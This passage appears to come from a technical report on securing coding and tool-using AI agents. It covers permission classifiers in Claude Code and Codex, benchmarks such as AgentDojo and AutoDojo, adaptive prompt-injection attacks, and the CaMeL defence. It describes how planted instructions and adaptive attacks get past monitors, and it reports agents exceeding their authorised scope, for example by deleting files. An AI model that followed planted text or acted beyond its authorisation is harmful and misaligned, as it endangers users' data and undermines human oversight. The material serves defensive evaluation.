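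An agent might also keep trying to do something it shouldn't. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

When Claude Code runs unattended, there may be nobody to ask about a blocked action. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end the run in that case. According to the current documentation, Claude skips the blocked action and keeps working. This prevents a misunderstanding from ending a long job, but it also removes a useful safeguard against an agent that keeps trying blocked actions.

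Users can overrule a refusal within limits. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse it again. In Claude Code, a user can approve a blocked action from a list or give permission in the conversation. Anthropic requires permission given in the conversation to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. Such permission normally covers one action.

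Restrictions work similarly. If the user writes "don't delete anything", the classifier treats this as a reason to block deletions it would otherwise allow. But it reads the restriction from the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm limit to write a deny rule, which is a deterministic check.

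If the classifier fails to give a usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

### Anthropic's first measurements

Before the release, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first held 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff. The second held 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, taken from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The third held 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

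| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the wrong refusals, but it also lets through many dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. It lowers the rate of wrong refusals from 8.5%, or about one in every 12 actions, to 0.4%, or about one in 250. The higher rate would probably drive people back to skipping the checks, so Anthropic was probably right to give up some safety for usability.

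The 17% miss rate is the most informative of these figures because it comes from actions Claude really tried to take, but it rests on only 52 cases. Nine misses would give 17.3%, with a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) of about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that somebody noticed, which may have been easier for the classifier to recognise than those nobody did.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. It conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every command.

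### Later tests of auto mode

In its August announcement, Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

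This is weaker evidence than the tester study. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode would look better than it is if the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily. The announcement doesn't give the number of sessions.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withheld another. Anthropic then changed auto mode, mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On the withheld attacks, the changed auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from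 12% to 7%. The result on the withheld attacks is more convincing because Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the attacks it had seen.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test resistance to indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that it withheld from Anthropic and ran each one ten times, in Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026. An attack counted as successful if it had a serious and irreversible result, such as leaking private data.

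| Product and model | Mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, average for Anthropic's latest models | No permission checks | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

The absence of successful attacks in auto mode is little evidence that auto mode itself works, because attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded less than once in a thousand attempts even without permission checks. Anthropic acknowledges that the results mostly measure the underlying models. The test gives better evidence for Auto-review. With it, attacks on OpenAI's model succeeded about two-thirds less often than in full access mode, though the sandbox may account for part of that reduction.

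Ten runs of one scenario are also much less informative than ten different scenarios. If the 72 scenarios are a fair sample of similar attacks, about 4% of such attacks could still work even though none of the 72 did. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, not the models in the test or auto mode. It used its own browser connection, without the safeguards built into either company's browser extension. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

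### OpenAI's figures for Auto-review

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox in a sample of OpenAI's internal use from March 2026. Including actions that stayed in the sandbox, 99.93% of all actions went ahead without a refusal. Codex stopped for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

These figures measure convenience. The 99.1% comes from requests that users had themselves approved, so it shows that the reviewer usually agrees with people, which is weak evidence of good judgement given how people answer prompts.

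OpenAI tested safety largely on artificial cases, because dangerous actions are rare in its own staff's work. The reviewer missed 9.7% of cases in which an agent overstepped through unintended data transfers, weakened security or irreversible operations. It missed 0.7% of prompt injections meant to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. It refused at least one action in 96.1% of a harder set of whole sessions, which is a looser standard than catching every dangerous action.

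A footnote more relevant to people's files reports that the miss rate rose from 0.7% to 9.8% when OpenAI included injections that deleted or tampered with data. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed these because the damage wasn't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That may be fair for a test folder that a developer can rebuild, but a person whose only copy of a tax return was in the folder would consider the damage serious.

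OpenAI's testers also found cases in which they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode published, and it reported a far higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, wrote 128 requests for routine technical work, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stale files. Many requests didn't make clear exactly what the agent should touch. An answer key listed the permitted targets for each request.

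Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. According to the answer key, 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

Only a small part of the difference comes from edits that auto mode, by design, doesn't review. Of the 253 actions, 93 were direct edits to files in the workspace, which Claude Code allows without consulting the classifier, and 51 of those edits were out of scope. The agent often made them because it couldn't find the usual command for the job. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it still missed 64 of 91 out-of-scope ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 legitimate ones (31.9%).

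Most of the difference comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, and someone had recognised each as a problem. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so that a small misreading of the request would lead to a forbidden one. They describe the benchmark as a stress test and say its result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

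Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found another reason in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In November, they ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on a third programming agent, Qwen Code. The three agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions. In 132 of them, the agent broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose files, but the answer key permits deleting only the user's own.

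A human reviewer with the same information couldn't have known that rule either. The miss rates therefore reflect less badly on the classifier, and this also casts doubt on Ji and colleagues' description of their key as a mechanical application of each request's limits. But the classifier is still partly at fault, because it often failed to block actions in unclear cases. Anthropic's published policy counts a target that the agent picked for itself as unauthorised, so in those cases the classifier should block the action and let the agent ask.

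Under the original requests, Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%). These figures aren't a fair comparison of the products, because each reviewer judged a different agent's actions. Yang and colleagues also made Codex seek approval for commands inside the sandbox, which it doesn't normally do. More worryingly, none of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Codex's reviewer, for example, blocked 7% of forbidden actions and 10% of permitted ones.

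Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the recorded actions again:

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
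| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model didn't reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It reduced them for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model declined to answer in the second stage, which made the product block the actions.

The experiment also bears on the companies' disagreement about whether the reviewer should see tool results. In the same test run on several models, showing the reviewer these results made no overall difference to the miss rate when the request didn't state the user's limits. When the request did state them, tool results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%, because the reviewer could check who owned a job or a file. Anthropic's decision to remove tool results therefore increases misses most when the user has stated the limits precisely.

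Codex's remaining errors came instead from its reviewer weighing risk against authorisation, as OpenAI designed it to do. In one run with the limits stated, the reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk but approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. But a user who has said "only my files" probably expects that limit to hold for small deletions too.

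Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The added sentences were always complete and correct because the researchers took them from the answer key, whereas a hurried user will leave things out. Still, writing "delete only the PDF duplicates in this folder, and nothing from before 2024" takes a few seconds and may protect files better than a stronger reviewer would.

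### Willison's objection

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published the day Anthropic launched auto mode, Willison (2026) objected to AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections.

Yang and colleagues' data illustrate his point. They ran Claude Code's default classifier three times on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, with the original requests included, and it missed 13, 10, and 16 of them. A deterministic check can also be wrong, but it makes the same errors on every run, so someone can find and correct them.

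In July, Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" and that the main risks were far lower than with an average human reviewer. After the August figures appeared, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode was better than asking people to approve actions all day. He noted that it had still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the injection results. He still favoured keeping dangerous tools and data out of an agent's reach.

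Soon afterward, however, the security researcher Rehberger got an attack past auto mode in small samples, using a method Trajectory Labs had not tested, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Anthropic replied that auto mode was a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary was operating-system isolation and control of network traffic. Anthropic thereby conceded most of Willison's point, and its position is hard to reconcile with Wu's confidence in July.

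Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that they don't expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees. They defend giving up that certainty because a model can take the user's intention into account. Their argument is reasonable, but against a determined attacker, a reviewer that is usually right protects a password file much less than making it impossible for the agent to open the file.

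## AgentDojo and adaptive attacks: measuring resistance to planted instructions

Researchers measure an agent's resistance to prompt injection by planting instructions in what it reads and counting how often it follows them. AgentDojo, a simulated environment released in 2024, is one of the most popular tests of this kind. Several defences that scored well on it later failed against attackers who adapted the planted instructions to each defence.

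### Simulated accounts and planted goals

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides four settings with invented data. In each, an agent runs in the usual loop, and its tool calls change a simulated environment, such as an inbox or bank account.

| Setting | What the tools handle | User tasks | Attacker goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Email, calendar, cloud storage | 40 | 6 | 240 |
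| Slack | Team messages, web pages, files | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | Searches and bookings | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | Payments and statements | 16 | 9 | 144 |

A user task is an ordinary request, such as counting the day's appointments. An attacker goal is something the user would not want, such as sending a security code to a stranger. AgentDojo pairs every task with every goal in the same setting, which gives 629 attack cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports over 900. The planted text is placed where the agent will read it during the task and where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in the body of an email.

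### How one case is scored

In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a file. One attacker goal in that setting is to get money sent to the attacker's account. The agent does the task once with clean data and once with the planted text, and ordinary code checks what happened to the account. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

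AgentDojo reports three scores:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of attack cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The clean run of the bill task counts once towards benign utility. The attacked run can end in several ways:

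| What the agent does | Counts towards utility under attack | Counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pays only the bill | Yes | No |
| Pays the bill and the attacker | No | Yes |
| Pays only the attacker | No | Yes |
| Pays nobody | No | No |

Because banking has nine attacker goals, the bill task contributes nine cases to each of the last two scores.

The attack success rate means little without the other two scores, since an agent that did nothing would have a rate of zero. A weak model can also look safe. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they followed the planted text.

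The scoring can also miss a data leak. One of the attacker's travel goals required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal information to the attacker. OpenAI's GPT-4o never did both, so the attack success rate was 0%, but it often did one of them. If it sent only the email, the user's private data leaked, but AgentDojo still recorded a failed attack.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

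A fixed attack uses text written before the defence existed. A defence can block it by recognising familiar phrases, so blocking it is weak evidence of how the defence would handle new ones. In AgentDojo's first tests, the success rate of a single planted message against GPT-4o ranged from about 23% to 48% depending on small changes to the message.

An adaptive attacker learns how a defence works or watches how it responds, then revises the planted text until an attack succeeds. Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows a system's design. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, including adaptive ones, but many developers tested their defences only on fixed attacks. In a survey of 78 papers, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 14 of the 37 papers on attacks used automated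 optimisation, while tests of defences still relied mainly on handwritten text.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

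The researchers tested eight of the defences on 80 cases from AgentDojo's office, messaging and travel settings. They used different tests for the other four, and two of those defences were designed mainly to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they expected to work best from three kinds of automated attack and a human contest. The automated attacks scored each attempt and used the score to produce the next one. The contest had more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

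These are the results of the automated attacks on the eight defences tested in AgentDojo:

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Mark the text by source, or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections with a classifier | Above 90% |
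| PIGuard | Detects injections with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the attack success rate had been as low as 1% for the two defences in the first row and 2% for MetaSecAlign. In a selected group of challenges, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

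These rates do not predict how often a real attack would work, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers generous conditions. The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the automated attacks on detectors received the detector's confidence score. Somebody who plants a document in a stranger's folder usually gets no such feedback. The rates also can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because the tests differed. But they are strong evidence that the original near-zero scores measured resistance to particular attack texts, which developers had mistaken for resistance to attackers.

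### AutoDojo: adapting with less information

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker much less information. It extends AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, by generating new attacks for each agent. The automated attacker isn't told which defence is in place, and its only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded. It has six rounds to revise its attacks.

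The adaptive attack got past several defences that had looked strong. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with the fixed attack to 28.0% with the adaptive one. Against DataFilter, which removes suspected injections from what the agent reads, it rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. The increase was smaller on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, where the success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to 4.6%.

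As in the tests of auto mode, a strong model can make any defence look effective. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time without any added defence. A strict defence can also score well by making the agent less useful. When there was no attack, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector cut the share of tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because they also removed harmless text the agent needed.

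Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much the user had left open, and attacks succeeded most often on the most open requests. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user told GPT-4o-mini to do whatever a document asked, such as everything on a to-do list. For the two kinds of more specific request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. PIGuard let through 54.2% of AutoDojo's attacks on the most open requests and 17.3% of those on fully specified ones.

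Filters struggle with open requests because the planted text can pass as one more item on the list without looking like an instruction to the model. In the folder task, "add up these invoices" is therefore much safer than "deal with whatever in this folder needs doing".

### Why a low rate grows with repetition

Attackers can retry, and their success rate rises with the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues report that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. They call this a coding test, but the figures could instead come from a broader Gray Swan test of tool use, which Anthropic has reported separately from its coding tests. For the later Opus 4.7, the rates on a Gray Swan benchmark were, as noted earlier, about 0.1% with one attempt and 5–6% with a hundred. The two models may not have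 faced the same test, so the difference between their rates is not a reliable measure of progress.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 0.1% per attempt and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

| Model | One attempt | 100 attempts, if independent | 100 attempts, measured |
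|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | About 9.5% | 5–6% |

The measured rates are lower than the calculated ones, even though an attacker who learns from failures should do better than one who repeats independent guesses. Rounding alone could explain the gap for Opus 4.7, since a true rate of 0.06% would give a calculated rate of 5.8%, but it can't explain the gap for Opus 4.5.

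A better explanation is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attacker can never succeed in 92 of 100 scenarios, but has a 1.25% chance per attempt in each of the other eight. The average success rate for one attempt is still 0.1%. After a hundred attempts, the attacker has probably succeeded in about 72% of the eight weak scenarios, which is 5.7% of the total. With more attempts, the attacker eventually succeeds in nearly all eight. Users have no easy way to tell whether they are in a weak scenario.

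An attacker can also send the same attack to many people. If it worked on 0.1% of the agents that read it, and agents read it in 100,000 inboxes, it would still compromise about 100 agents.

Published attack success rates depend on the counting method. In a browser test by Anthropic, the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, but the company reported the share of all attacks that succeeded. That share was 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The share of environments breached at least once could be higher than 1.4%.

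Attack success also depends on the kind of work the agent does. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. A company that quoted only the coding result would be very misleading about an agent that also operates a user's desktop.

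Newer models do considerably better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's July 2026 figures for Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The headline overstates these results, because zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, and the Gray Swan rate is above zero. Anthropic has released several models since July, so these figures may be out of date.

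### What the benchmarks leave out

AgentDojo's attack scores measure only harm that an attacker intends. If an agent deleted a user's files by mistake, as in the September incident, AgentDojo would at most record an unfinished task. A model could therefore have a low attack success rate and still mishandle files.

The simulated settings are also much simpler than a person's disk. Each gives the agent a fixed set of 11 to 28 tools for jobs such as searching an inbox, and the data for a task runs to at most about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. The agent doesn't write scripts that follow junctions, and there are no old API tokens in unrelated folders. AgentDojo is therefore a weak test of a sandbox or a folder limit. Newer benchmarks are more realistic. DTap, which Ma and colleagues describe, has more than fifty simulated environments modelled on widely used services such as Google Workspace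 and PayPal.

In many tests, the user's request also contains the whole task. Wang and colleagues point out that this favours defences that ignore everything else the agent reads. Real agents often have to follow a configuration file or decide what to do next from what they find. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI for such tasks and tried eight defences on it. None provided strong, explainable protection while keeping the agent useful and fast.

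AgentDojo also leaves out long sessions. It gives the agent one task and then starts afresh, so it doesn't test injections that wait for a later request. Programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex can work through many requests in one session. When the conversation gets too long, a model replaces the earlier part with a summary.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 of these automatic summaries in the two products, and every one entered the conversation as a message from the user. A defence that works out what the agent is allowed to do from the user's request may therefore treat a stranger's words as the user's own. In one test, the user had stated whom to pay, but a planted notice named a different account. Rules derived from the user's own words never allowed a payment to the attacker's account, but rules derived from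 the summary did in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another.

Fei and colleagues fix this by giving the rule-writing model only the user's original messages, checked for tampering, while the agent continues to work from the summary. No attack succeeded in 40 AgentDojo runs with this change. That is a small sample, but the change removes the cause of the confusion and doesn't depend on detecting the attack.

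### Why researchers moved enforcement outside the model

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, all of which relied on a model to resist hostile text or a detector to recognise it. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, but combining several detectors did not stop adaptive attacks.

A deterministic check on the agent's actions makes the attacker's task harder. Suppose the harness allows payments only to accounts the user has named. The attacker may still get the model to request a payment to another account, but the harness will refuse it, however the planted instructions are worded. To succeed, the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules permit.

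Such rules can also block the user's own work. In the bill task, the payee's account number is in the file, not in the user's request, so this rule would block the legitimate payment too. If the rule accepted account numbers from files, the attacker could supply one. Debenedetti and colleagues found a similar problem when they had the model choose its tools before reading any untrusted data. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, but in 17% of cases the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

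AutoDojo's results support limiting an agent's actions. For three designs that do this, including Progent, the attack success rate stayed at or below 11% for every kind of request. But one of the three, DRIFT, reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. DRIFT also uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task, and AutoDojo's attacks raised the attack success rate against it on GPT-4o-mini from 2.6% to 6.4%.

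Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers have tested most of these designs on fixed attacks, the same method that made the earlier defences look strong. Rewording an attack should help less against a fixed rule than against a classifier, but a rule can still be too broad, and a model that writes the rules can make mistakes.

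## CaMeL: keeping untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") is a research system in which a language model plans an agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text. A planted document can still put a wrong value into one of those actions, but it can't add a new action. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described the system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The system builds on an earlier proposal by Willison.

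### Two models, one without tools

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model has no tools. It reads emails, web pages and anything else an attacker might have written, and Willison assumed that it might "go rogue at any moment".

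Ordinary software called the controller passes work between the two models. Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores the text under the name `$VAR1`, and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
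3. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model never receives the email or the summary, so instructions planted in the email don't reach the model that has the tools. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model chooses from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

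Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and unpleasant to use. A single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would also undo the protection.

The CaMeL researchers found a further gap, which Willison (2025) accepted in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes give the document's name and Bob's email address. The privileged model sensibly plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and email it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and a line planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then carries out exactly the planned actions, but sends the document to the attacker.

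### From a request to a program

CaMeL keeps the two models but replaces the controller with an interpreter, which runs a program and checks its steps.

1. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, a language that models already write well.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has to return the value in a set form, such as an email address.
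3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. It also keeps track of which values came from which others, so an address extracted from an untrusted email is untrusted too.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

The CaMeL paper calls these labels capabilities. Hardy's capabilities were tokens that let a program use a particular file, whereas CaMeL's are records attached to data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a policy that uses these records to let the agent change a password only if the new password comes from a trusted source.

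CaMeL also helps privacy because the planning model doesn't receive the contents of the user's files. In the folder task, the company that runs the planning model would learn that the user wants a summary of some invoices, but it wouldn't receive the invoices or the tax return. The researchers suggest that the quarantined model could be smaller, since extracting a value is easier than writing a plan, and could run on the user's own computer. In Claude Code and Codex, by contrast, whatever the agent reads normally goes to the model's provider.

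### Sending Bob the document

For the request about Bob, a simplified program might look like this:

```python
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose that other people can edit the notes, and that the user has already shared the document with Bob. The interpreter would then record labels like these:

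| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A file that other people can edit | The people at the meeting |
| `name` and `address` | The notes, through the quarantined model | The people at the meeting |
| `document` | The user's drive, chosen using `name` | The user and Bob |

Suppose also that the email policy lets the agent send a file only to people who already have permission to read it. If the notes haven't been tampered with, `address` is Bob's, and the interpreter sends the email. If a planted line has replaced Bob's address with the attacker's, the interpreter doesn't need to recognise the line as an attack. It refuses the call or asks the user because the attacker doesn't have permission to read the file.

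In practice, Bob may be asking for the document because he doesn't have access to it. The same policy would then block the legitimate email until the user approved it. An office worker can make that decision, though, because it concerns a named file and an address.

An attacker could also leave the address alone and change the document's name. The interpreter would then check whether Bob is allowed to read the substituted file. This would stop the agent from sending him the payroll if he had no access to it, but not from sending him last year's proposal instead of this year's.

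### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's security by two requirements. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls must stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it can't create a new branch. The second is that the interpreter must enforce the chosen policies on every tool call. Without any policies, the attack on Bob's address would succeed even though control-flow integrity would still hold.

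These guarantees depend on several assumptions. The request must be the user's own. If someone pastes in an attacker's prompt, as the Anthropic employee did in the February exercise, the planning model will turn it into a program. Someone must also label the data sources correctly and write policies that forbid the harmful actions. Finally, the interpreter must track every way one value can affect another, and later researchers found that it misses some.

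CaMeL's guarantees also cover attacks but not the planning model's own mistakes. If the model misreads a request to summarise a folder and writes a program that deletes duplicates, the interpreter will run it unless a policy forbids the deletions. And if a tool can run a whole script, the policy checks only the call that starts the script, so an agent with such a tool would still need a sandbox.

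### Results on AgentDojo

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that AgentDojo scored two attacks as successful. In one, the agent quoted some hotel reviews, and AgentDojo counted the attack as a success because the quotation contained the attacker's text, which is only a flaw in the scoring. In the other, the user told the agent to make whatever payment a document specified, and the attacker had changed the document. The CaMeL researchers consider this outside their threat model because the user had chosen to let the document determine the payment, but the user could still lose money.

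CaMeL makes an agent more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL uses 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. Narisetty and colleagues list the same ratios beside the 77% result, but that result used o3, so the ratios probably come from a different set-up.

*How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, a page by Schmidt Sciences, describes CaMeL as "able to resist nearly all known exploits". Schmidt Sciences is a funder of Florian Tramèr, one of the CaMeL researchers. Results on AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks are too narrow to support that claim.

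### Why later tests found a higher cost

Other researchers have run CaMeL with different models, and it completed far fewer tasks than the original 77%. Garby and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each, with CaMeL's policies on and off. Nikolaou and colleagues ran all 97 tasks once. None of these runs included an attack:

| Test | Model | Policies | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
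| Garby and colleagues, banking | GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (71%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all settings | Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 49 of 97 (51%) |

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports an even lower figure for CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks, and SecureClaw completed 59. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, while 4 succeeded against SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their test, which may account for some of the tasks it failed.

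The planning model clearly matters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small one. In 22 of the 97 tasks that Nikolaou and colleagues ran, the program passed the checks but didn't do what the user wanted. The banking results are better evidence about the policies, because only the policies changed between the runs. The estimates are very uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks (the 95% confidence interval for the 38% figure is about 11% to 64%), but turning the policies on cut the completion rate by nearly half with both models.

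Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs with the policies off and in none of 588 with them on, so most of the protection on this benchmark came from planning in advance. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. For example, a program that summarises recent payments would not include a call to send one. However, the benchmark probably understates how much the policies help, because an attacker who knew how CaMeL worked would concentrate on the values the program uses, as in the example of Bob's address.

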